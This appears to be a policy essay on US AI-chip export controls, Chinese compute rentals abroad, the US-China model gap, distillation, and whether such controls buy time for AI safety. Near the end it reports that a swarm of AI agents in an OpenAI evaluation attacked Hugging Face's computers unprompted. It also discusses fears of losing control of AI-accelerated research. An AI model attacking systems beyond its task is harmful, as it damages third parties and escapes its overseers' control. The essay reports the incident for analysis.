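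All of this was legal because American export law applied to the chips and not to their use over a network. BIS said in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein. A Malaysian company could therefore buy H100s legally and rent them to a Chinese one. TechSpot quotes a data-centre executive in Singapore calling this "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted the best hardware and needed to stay within the rules. Asia Times reports that Beijing's preference for domestic chips in China's own data centres adds to the demand.

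Renting probably gives Chinese companies more compute than smuggling does. ChinaTalk estimates that they rented about a million H100e at the end of 2025, one and a half times Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips. King (2026) calculated in May that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be adding more than 60% to China's AI compute (*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*), and ChinaTalk's figures imply 57%. Both figures are estimates, because cloud companies do not publish who rents what. ChinaTalk argues that the American government cannot know either unless it makes cloud companies identify their customers.

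According to The Straits Times, the Institute for Progress (IFP) forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggling. ServerNews, a Russian technology site, cites a South China Morning Post report that puts the rented compute at 2.8 million H100e by then, up from 1 million in 2026. If both forecasts cover the same rented compute, Chinese companies would have about 9 million H100e in total at the end of 2027, including about 600,000 from smuggled chips. Both forecasts predate the new American rule, so they indicate roughly how much compute the rule could take away.

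### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days, the Biden administration had tried to restrict rentals. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. It divided countries into close allies, adversaries such as China, and a large middle group that included Switzerland and Saudi Arabia. Each country in the middle group could import chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP, speed multiplied by bit length) of up to 790 million between 2025 and 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). The US government could double the cap for a country that adopted similar controls. Cloud companies vetted by the US government could build data centres in these countries outside the cap.

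The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. TechSpot reports that it would have made leasing restricted chips abroad to Chinese customers a violation. Exporters had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it considered too broad and too difficult to police. Companies and allied governments had also protested against it.

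BIS did not repeal the rule for another 18 months, which left companies unsure which parts still applied. In November 2026, it removed most of the provisions, including the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept both an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

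### The rule of 19 November 2026

Under the new rule, a company needs a licence to export advanced chips, or to re-export or transfer them abroad, if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to certain customers. The customers are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, which includes China. The rule applies to data centres anywhere abroad. Compute is significant above 12 million TPP. Since an H100 has a TPP of 15,832, the limit is

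$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}832} \approx 758 \text{ H100s}$$

or about 333 B200s. INF Tech's chips in Indonesia would exceed it about seven times over, and Tencent's in Japan 45 times.

The limit of 758 H100s is small for a large developer. At full speed, that many chips would need nearly 11 months to train GPT-4, and at a more realistic 40% of full speed, more than two years. Training Grok 3 in 100 days took at least 135,000 H100s on the earlier assumptions, nearly 180 times the limit. BIS has therefore set the limit low enough to cover companies that only adapt existing models or run them for customers.

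Several provisions make the limit harder to avoid:

- BIS adds up the compute in linked data centres, meaning sites joined by a network that share work and run as a single system.
- A data centre that bought its chips for other customers comes under the rule if it later starts to provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese ones.
- The de minimis rule does not apply, so a foreign server maker cannot escape the licence requirement because American chips make up only a small part of a product's value.

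Data centres that already provided this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS cannot remove chips from a data centre in Johor, but an operator that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips has a strong reason to comply. An operator that already has all the chips it needs for a five-year contract has less reason to.

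Another part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. The commerce secretary found a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent there would end up elsewhere, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent are exempt, though the exporter has to report the sales. A Malaysian operator therefore needs a licence to bring chips into Malaysia, but Microsoft doesn't unless it plans to rent more than the limit to ByteDance.

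BIS also narrowed the ways foundries can accept orders from chip designers it has not approved. This could make it harder for a Chinese company to have a chip made abroad under a false description. BIS has treated the foundries' checks as a safeguard against this since January 2025.

### Disputes over enforcement, allies and the law

BIS has a small staff for this work. Tan cites reports by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that BIS already struggles to check exports of physical goods. Cloud companies will therefore do most of the checking, and they have to find out who owns their customers. Tan recommended in May that BIS start with companies on the Entity List and examine applications only for clusters large enough to train frontier models. The low limit of 758 H100s adds to the burden because far more customers will exceed it than would exceed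 a limit set at that size. But a high limit would make it easier to divide a large job between providers that don't know about each other.

The political will to enforce the rule is also in doubt. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which is an odd thing for an agency to say about its own regulation. Days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said publicly that the Commerce Department was late to act on Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes a choice between making deals with China and enforcing the controls strictly, with something in between most likely.

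Countries that host the data centres stand to lose business. Analysts expect Southeast Asia's data-centre market to exceed \$30 billion by 2030, and Tan says much of the new capacity is for Chinese customers. He warns that operators tired of American paperwork could switch to Chinese chips. That threat is weak for now because Huawei doesn't have enough chips even for China, but it will grow if Chinese production increases.

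Tan also describes a possible loss of intelligence if Chinese developers can't rent from American cloud companies. American agencies can legally collect information about foreigners from these companies, so they may learn something about Chinese AI from what Chinese developers rent. This is a reason to let the developers rent from Amazon or Oracle, but a much weaker reason to let them rent from a Japanese or Malaysian company.

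The rule leaves out data centres in the United States, since selling a chip to an American data centre is not an export. Some Chinese customers might move their work there. Tan thinks they have preferred other countries because American agencies can watch them more easily in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would cover data centres both in the United States and abroad by defining remote access as an export. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 (Li 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but the Senate had not passed it when BIS issued its rule. Senators have proposed other bills, including one to make the Commerce Department track AI chips after export.

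Lawyers may challenge the rule on several grounds. BIS relied on a 2018 export control law to put it into effect without first asking for comments, which it is accepting until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". A data centre accused over its past services could point to BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014. BIS has a stronger case on new exports, because Tan and others agree that it can attach conditions to the sale of a chip, including limits on how the buyer uses it.

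China has protested but not retaliated. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, said China's response would depend on how much the rule hurt Chinese companies. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University, quoted in The Straits Times, said Beijing was keeping the dispute separate from the truce but could escalate again if the next American chip measure went further. Beijing may have to decide how to respond before it knows how strict BIS will be, because its suspensions of the rare earth and gallium controls both run out in January 2027, while the data centres have until 17 February to get their licences.

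## From less computing power to slower AI progress

Chip controls slow Chinese AI only if Chinese developers would have used the missing compute to build better models sooner. The length of the delay depends on how fast compute is growing across the industry. When it is growing fast, even a large shortage causes a fairly short delay.

### Turning a compute gap into months

Suppose a leader has $k$ times as much compute as a follower, and both multiply their compute by $g$ every year. The follower reaches the leader's present level when $g^t = k$, so the delay in years is

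$$t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln g}$$

World AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the leader has ten times as much compute,

$$t = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln 3.3} = \frac{2.30}{1.19} \approx 1.9 \text{ years, or 23 months}$$

Sales of new compute have grown more slowly, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the delay is 30 months. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needs of large AI models double every 6 to 10 months, which gives a delay of 20 to 33 months.

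The delay depends on the logarithm of $k$, so it is fairly insensitive to changes in $k$. If compute grows 3.3-fold a year, halving the follower's compute adds seven months to the delay, regardless of how much compute the follower started with.

A tenfold gap in computing power is too large for the United States and China as a whole, but reasonable between their leading developers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the two countries' combined share of frontier computing power at about 90%. If China has 14%, as ChinaTalk's count implies, the United States has about 76%, or 5.4 times as much, and the delay is 17 months. But individual developers train the models, and the gap between the leading ones is larger. Dozens of Chinese developers share China's compute, while OpenAI alone had more than half as much as all of them together at the end of 2025.

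### Better algorithms and the division of compute

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train and scores about 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, scores 139 and took $4.0 \times 10^{24}$ operations, less than a fifth as many. The compute needed to match GPT-4 therefore fell at least fivefold in 22 months, or about 2.5-fold a year. The real improvement was probably larger, since R1 was much better than GPT-4. But these figures leave out failed experiments and any computing used to generate training data with other models.

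If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor $a$ each year, and both sides know the same methods, the follower matches the leader's present ability after

$$t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln g + \ln a}$$

With $a = 2.5$, the 23 months become 13. If the leader keeps its methods secret and the follower learns each one six months late, the delay grows by a little under three months.

The follower can also divide its compute differently. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025 and the rest to run models for users. If a Chinese developer had a tenth as much compute in total but put 80% of it into research and training, the gap in research and training compute would be about sixfold. If serving customers left only 25% for research and training, that gap would be twentyfold.

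| Assumptions, starting from a tenfold gap | Delay |
|---|---|
| Compute alone | 23 months |
| Algorithms also improve 2.5-fold a year | 13 months |
| The same, with 80% of the follower's compute and 50% of the leader's going to research and training | 10 months |
| The same, with 25% of the follower's and 50% of the leader's | 17 months |

Blablová and Rahman report that the Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent planned to protect training by keeping their Nvidia chips for it and running finished models on Huawei chips. A developer can also publish its model, which lets other companies run it on their own hardware.

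Final training runs can be surprisingly small. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot released in November 2025, took $4.2 \times 10^{24}$ operations. About 1,400 H100s running at 40% of full speed could have done that in 90 days. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, released four months earlier, is roughly 120 times as high, though it calls that figure speculative. Grok 4 scored only two points higher, 147 compared with 145. Chip controls could not have prevented a run as small as Moonshot's, but they could reduce the number of experiments it tried beforehand or the size of the model it attempted next.

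### The measured gap

From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index came from the United States. The best Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses a method borrowed from school examinations. It treats models as students and tasks as questions, and estimates an ability $\theta$ for each model and a difficulty $\delta$ for each task so that the chance of success is

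$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}$$

A model of average ability for a task has an even chance of solving it. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 12 times as high.

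CAISI found that V4 looked only about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose. DeepSeek's technical paper put the gap at three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. V4 got 97% on one mathematics exam, compared with 100% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites programs in another programming language, V4 got 44% and GPT-5.5 got 78%. CAISI's own figure deserves more weight because developers can't tune a model to questions they have never seen, and because CAISI chose its tests before it had the results. That figure may still be somewhat high. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and that an independent index showed a roughly constant gap while CAISI found a widening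 one.

The size of the gap also depends on how it is measured. Developers release models in jumps, as scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains, so an analyst can count from the American model just above the Chinese one, from the one just below, or between two smoothed trend lines. In the first months of 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models (finished models that developers publish for download) were four months behind closed ones and eight points lower on its index. It compares those eight points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart, so the same shortfall can be counted as four months or eight.

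Moonshot narrowed the gap in July 2026 with Kimi K3. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), the model cost 40% less than Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and finished ahead of it in Arena's ranking, which is based on users' votes on models' answers. Kimi K3 also scored 13 points higher than its predecessor on the index compiled by Artificial Analysis (2026). Axios concluded that an American lead of six to twelve months might have collapsed.

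A week later, British and American government testers found a larger difference, as Woodward and Rogoyski describe. On 41 recent flaws in a widely used piece of browser software, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, while the best closed models did so on about 20. In a simulated company network, it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest American models. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure what the models could do, so ordinary users would have seen a smaller difference. Still, a model that is near the frontier in conversation can be well behind it on long, difficult tasks.

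Several widely quoted figures measure the gap between Chinese and US models in scores rather than time. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found a 6% gap in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October. Such percentages shrink when tests become too easy, because every good model gets close to full marks. V4 trailed by three points in mathematics, but the odds differed twelvefold across all of CAISI's tasks.

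The best estimates of the gap in months between American and Chinese models date from the first half of 2026 and range from four to eight. Kimi K3 probably narrowed the gap towards the low end of that range. Whether it has narrowed or widened since then is less certain. CFR suggested in the spring that it might widen because American companies were using AI to speed up their own development, and by November the next Chinese flagship models were late.

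All of these measurements compare released models, so they leave out stronger models that a company uses internally. They also don't count how many copies of a model a country can run. Two countries with equally good models would still differ greatly in AI research, cyber operations or commercial services if one could run ten times as many copies.

### Whether chip shortages caused the delay

A seven-month gap is shorter than the 13 months in the simple calculation, but that calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. Using the national ratio of 5.4 instead of ten lowers the result to about ten months. This is close enough to seven to suggest that compute matters, but the calculation is much too rough to prove it.

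Money and a head start could also explain much of the gap. By Stanford's figures, American private investment in AI was \$285.9 billion, 23 times China's \$12.4 billion. Those figures leave out state funds and what large companies spend from their own profits, so the true ratio is smaller. The controls may also have caused some of the difference, since investors have less reason to fund a developer that can't get chips. But OpenAI already led before the first broad controls, in October 2022, could have had much effect.

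Efficient training has not put DeepSeek ahead of its American rivals, although the company once seemed to be the strongest evidence that the controls had failed. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on Nvidia's export-compliant H800s, and R1 scored about the same as xAI's much more expensive Grok 3, which came out a month later. But DeepSeek's V3.2, released in December 2025, scored slightly below o4-mini, a small model that OpenAI had released that April, and V4 was eight months behind on CAISI's tests. American developers can use efficient methods too, and when both sides learn to do more with each chip, the side with more chips keeps its advantage. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, which matched R1's score with a similar amount of compute.

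Scarcity may nevertheless have changed what Chinese developers worked on. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted how often programmers copied software projects on the site GitHub in the weeks around four American policy decisions. Weekly copies per project related to language models rose by 0.143 among developers they classed as Chinese and by 0.012 among those they classed as American. They also found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers wrote relatively more papers on efficiency, including compressing models and running them on small devices.

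The study presents this as an association, and there are good reasons not to treat it as causal. It inferred developers' countries from the time of day, assigning everything up to hour 17 to China. GitHub's public records use universal time, so that group would include Europe's working day and the American morning. One of the four decisions was the rule of 2 December 2024, and DeepSeek released V3 three weeks later, which gave programmers an obvious reason to copy Chinese projects. The efficiency measure compares numbers of papers rather than their share of all AI papers, and Chinese output was growing quickly in every part of the field. The study gives a plausible account of how shortages encourage openness and efficiency, but it does not measure whether they delayed Chinese models or made them worse.

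More direct evidence appeared in November 2026, when BIS restricted the renting of American chips abroad. Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign compute, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times. That would delay Kimi K4 until about mid-2027. In the calculation above, an extra six months corresponds to a company losing about two-thirds of its compute, which is believable for one that trains its models abroad. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

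KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive for Kimi K3. If so, Kimi K3 is poor evidence against chip controls, even though it seemed to erase the American lead, because Moonshot built it with chips the controls did not cover.

Z.ai, another leading Chinese developer, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 in November and now hopes to finish training by the end of the year. The new rule can't have caused that delay, since it had been in force for only a week when Reuters reported the delay. One of Reuters' sources partly blamed American companies' defences against copying, and said the rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) but, according to the company, performs like models with two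 to three trillion. Z.ai is less exposed to the rule than Moonshot because it has begun to use its own data centre with Chinese chips.

Larger companies are affected as well. Tencent said in November that its next model would be late, and Alibaba expected slower growth in its cloud business until 2028. In EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), Counterpoint Research analyst Wei Sun attributed the delays to chip controls. Much of this evidence comes from anonymous sources or company forecasts, and developers have a reason to blame US controls for disappointing models. But several companies gave compatible accounts in the same month, so compute probably now limits their schedules. Experts quoted by AFP in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) expect a short-term slowdown that also gives Beijing more reason to develop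 its own chips.

Blablová and Rahman wrote in 2025 that the effect made training models more expensive but did not prevent it. More than 90% of the 130 notable language models in their Chinese data from 2017 to 2024 used Western chips for training. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware appeared only in January 2024. Developers can use Chinese chips when they have to, but need more time, engineers and electricity to get the same model.

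### Open weights

A country can also obtain a model without training one. Anyone can download, run and adapt an open-weight model without the compute used to make it. Moonshot announced that it would publish Kimi K3's weights within two weeks of the model's release.

Running an open-weight model still requires chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill 2,800 gigabytes at eight bits each. Holding one copy in memory takes 20 of Nvidia's H200s, and serving many users takes more. Those chips are a tiny fraction of what training requires.

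Open models spread between the United States and China in both directions. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese developers made extensive use of American open models, and that American and Chinese researchers mentioned Chinese ones at similar rates. Chinese models hardly ever appear in American patents, perhaps because lawyers advise against mentioning them. Once a developer in either country publishes a model's weights, companies in the other can download and keep them, and chip controls cannot reverse that.

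### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer copy part of a stronger model's ability without access to its weights. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. If the answers include the stronger model's reasoning, the weaker model can also learn the intermediate steps. This saves the developer much of the work of finding out which training data and methods produce good answers.

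Constantin reports that in September 2026 Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot, and OpenAI accused users connected with Moonshot of trying to extract its models' reasoning. If each answer was 2,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and cost \$25 per million tokens, all 23 million would have cost about \$1.2 million, which is very little for a company that trains frontier models.

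Both accusers compete with Moonshot, but an account from a person familiar with the company also supports the view that distillation matters. The person told Reuters that stronger safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed Moonshot's work, and that it had started to distil Google's and Meta's latest models instead. Moonshot, Google and Meta did not immediately reply to Reuters' questions. The switch also shows that distillation is hard to stop, because every company with a strong enough model would have to protect access to its answers.

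By the earlier calculation, a follower that halves its compute needs through distillation cuts a 13-month delay to about nine months. It can't easily overtake the leader this way, because the leader has to build the better model first. Heavy distillation would therefore keep Chinese models fairly close to the frontier without reaching it, which is roughly what Epoch AI measured between 2023 and 2025. Distillation also makes the delays of late 2026 hard to attribute, because American companies improved their safeguards against it at about the time BIS restricted rented chips. If Kimi K4 comes out late, both changes will have contributed.

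### Export controls on models

The US government has begun to control finished models as well as chips. In June 2026 the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. The directive applied to one company's products, like the letter that stopped Nvidia's H20 sales in 2025. Woodward and Rogoyski connect the directive to the models' hacking ability. Anthropic had reported that a preview of its most advanced model found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser.

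Anthropic couldn't quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. The department also authorised release to certain trusted partners, according to a law firm's note that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. By November Anthropic was again selling its leading models to the public. The department may have dropped the licence requirement, or it may have kept it and granted licences.

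Licensing takes effect much faster for models than for chips, because a company can switch off access to a model within hours, while a chip already in a Chinese data centre keeps working for years. Withholding a model also prevents distillation, because other developers can't collect its answers to train their own models. But licensing works only for models that stay on their owner's computers. Once a Chinese company has published a model's weights, neither Beijing nor Washington can recall every copy. China's government encourages open release, and Xi Jinping called for more open-source development at the opening of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference.

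### Mineral controls and Western training runs

There is no documented case of China's mineral controls delaying a Western training run. As of mid-November 2026, mineral shortages had caused no known loss of AI chips. Developers were waiting for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), chip packaging and electricity instead.

Even a real loss of chips would have to be large to show up in release dates. Suppose a mineral shortage cut world production of AI chips by 10% for a whole year. Instead of growing from 1 to 3.3 units, total compute would grow to

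$$1 + 0.9 \times 2.3 = 3.07$$

At the usual growth rate, the industry would make up the difference in about three weeks. A shortage that closed factories for many months would be far more serious, but Chinese developers would suffer too, because many of them train on Nvidia chips from the same factories.

So far the mineral controls have had a clearer effect on the chip trade than on chip production. They helped persuade Washington to license the H20 again in July 2025, and any compute China gained from that decision went to Chinese developers.

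## The argument that chip controls make AI safer

Many supporters of chip controls hope that holding back Chinese developers will give American ones time to be careful. Written out in full, their argument has five premises:

1. The most dangerous AI capabilities require a very large amount of compute.
2. Chip controls keep that compute from some developers.
3. Those developers therefore reach the dangerous capabilities later, which lengthens the leader's lead.
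4. The leader spends part of its lead on making its models safe.
5. The restricted developers would have been less careful, or would have used the same capabilities to do more harm.

Chip controls delay developers without stopping them, so the benefit depends on whether someone uses the delay to make AI safer. Otherwise, the same dangers arrive some months later. The claim that the leader spends time on safety is therefore as necessary to the argument as the three claims about compute and the lead. The argument doesn't require Chinese developers to be more dangerous than American ones. If both were equally careful, extra safety work by the leader would still reduce the total risk, and Chinese companies could copy its methods.

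Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it could perhaps spend six months of that time making its own models safe. If the two countries were level, he said, both would keep going, and American opponents of regulation would be right that China could overtake the United States. He admitted that the plan might be futile. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) adds that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models sooner, with less testing.

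### Safety, military power and trade

A few days earlier, Amodei had made a different case for the same controls in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that if China got millions of chips, it could put more talent and industry into military AI than the United States and take a commanding lead. If China did not get them, the United States and its allies would have the most powerful models to themselves, at least for a time. McGuire likewise says the controls are meant to maximise America's advantage. The military case also explains Amodei's language at Davos in January 2026, when he compared H200 sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

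The commercial case is different again. A chip designer wants foreign customers to depend on its products, while a company that sells AI models wants its foreign competitors to have fewer chips. These aims lead to different rules:

| Aim | Rules that would serve it |
|---|---|
| Safety | Restrict chips for the largest training runs, relax the restriction for countries with good safety rules, and limit the speed of development at home |
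| Military advantage | Restrict chips for running models as well as training them, however careful the buyer is, and develop at full speed at home |
| Sales of American chips | License older chips and keep customers dependent on them |
| Sales of American models | Restrict chips and distillation, but leave American developers alone |

Amodei told ChinaTalk that renting chips to Chinese developers worried him less than exporting them, because an American provider can cut off a customer at once, whereas a buyer can keep using the chips to train new models. A government concerned mainly with safety might prefer that Chinese developers rent, since it could make their access depend on safety tests, but one concerned with military power would want to end large-scale renting too. Amodei also thought that large-scale renting should eventually end.

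The safety and military cases also call for opposite uses of the lead, and a developer can't use the same month for both. In January 2025 Amodei thought the United States might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one because AI systems can help build better AI systems. By September 2026 he wanted to slow that process down because he feared that people could lose control of it.

### Whether dangerous AI needs scarce chips

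Amodei expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars. Belfield wrote in 2024 that by 2030 a developer might train a model with $2 \times 10^{29}$ operations, about 10,000 times as many as were used to train GPT-4, on the equivalent of tens of millions of H100 chips. Those chips would provide several times the compute that Chinese companies now have in total.

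But the cost of any particular capability falls quickly. Amodei guessed that it drops about fourfold a year. At that rate, a model that costs \$10 billion to train today would cost \$625 million in two years and about \$40 million in four. He replies that developers spend the savings on better models, so the best model at any moment still takes the most chips. This is a good reply if the danger is falling behind another country, but a poor one if the danger is fixed, such as a model that can help terrorists make a biological weapon. Once many developers can afford to train such a model, the controls will only have delayed the danger. Belfield accepts that his proposals for controlling chips would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly or larger training runs stopped producing better models.

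Amodei was too optimistic about how well the controls would work. He wrote that smugglers could hide \$1 billion of trade but would find it hard to hide even \$10 billion. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 466,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025, which comes to about \$14 billion at \$30,000 each. The controls have still left each Chinese developer with far less compute than OpenAI.

Chinese developers are also short of money, as Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026. If they could not afford many more chips, tightening or loosening the controls would change the American lead by less than supporters of tighter controls expect.

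### How long a lead the controls could provide

In early 2026 American models were four to eight months ahead, far short of Amodei's two years. Anthropic argued in May that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping smuggling, foreign rentals and distillation. It cites a study that found the United States would then have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. As a rough check, the previous section's formula and growth rates give a delay of

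$$\frac{\ln 11}{\ln 3.3 + \ln 2.5} \approx 1.1 \text{ years, or 14 months}$$

if Chinese developers have all the new algorithms, and

$$\frac{\ln 11}{\ln 3.3} \approx 2.0 \text{ years, or 24 months}$$

if they neither invent nor copy any. Anthropic's range therefore fits the compute figure, but its upper end requires Chinese research to stand still. The same formula gave a longer delay than analysts have actually measured, so even 14 months may be too high.

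The shortage of chips has pushed Chinese developers towards more efficient methods, as Brookings also reports. Anthropic answers that finding such methods takes compute for experiments, so a developer with more chips will also find more improvements. That seems right for the race as a whole, but Chinese developers don't need to find every improvement themselves, because they can read about some and recover others through distillation.

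### How developers have used their lead

According to Quartz, Amodei's own January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, says the prize is so valuable that nobody in the race can be trusted to slow it. Events at his company, Anthropic, support this. METR, which evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

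American developers were ahead of Chinese ones throughout this period. The lead allowed Anthropic to slow down, but Anthropic sped up. The speed-up also makes a lead less useful for safety, because seven months now brings about as much progress as 14 months did before, and researchers still have only seven months to study the new models.

Anthropic did hold back some finished models. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, only to selected partners so they could repair their products. Anthropic reports that Firefox's makers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. This is the best example of a lead that made people safer. Even Kimi K3, which Moonshot released three months later, failed the government testers' browser test. If a Chinese company had published a model as good as Mythos Preview in April, attackers could have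 used it before the repairs were finished.

Keeping a model from the public does not necessarily slow development, however, because the company can still use it internally to build the next one. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described an unreleased model that scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's own researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) suggests several possible reasons for not releasing it, including danger and a wish not to speed up competitors. Outsiders have also found it hard to check how well Anthropic understands the risk of using such models internally. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small and imprecise staff survey.

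Both Anthropic and OpenAI eventually slowed some of their development. OpenAI says it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic also promised not to use any new frontier model for research on improving later ones during the first 14 days after training.

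These decisions do not show that a lead makes developers careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up AI research, and a swarm of agents in an OpenAI evaluation had, without being asked, attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In 2025 he had told ChinaTalk that people who wanted a pause should find compelling evidence of danger. The attack seems to have influenced him more than any change in the lead over China. OpenAI described its own pause as harmful to its competitive position, which suggests that it did not think it had time to spare.

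The lead may still have made slowing down acceptable. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would not cost the United States its lead, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) combines "holding the line on export controls" and safety talks with China. Nobody can say whether Anthropic would have postponed its training run if a Chinese company had been a week behind.

As a share of the lead, the delay is also close to what Amodei proposed in 2025. Six months out of two years is a quarter, and six weeks out of seven months is about a fifth. But for safety researchers, the length of the delay matters, not its share of the lead. In September Amodei hoped slowing down would gain a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. A lead of four to eight months is too short for that, even if a developer uses all of it.

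Critics think Anthropic's 14-day wait is trivial. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude will take AI from the start of rapid self-improvement to a decisive level, so the waits would total 84 days. Amodei answers that even a short wait prevents a new model from starting work on its successor immediately, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow. Amodei proposes that a law require 60 to 90 days. Over six generations, those waits would total 12 to 18 months, although the real delay would be shorter because researchers could keep working with older models.

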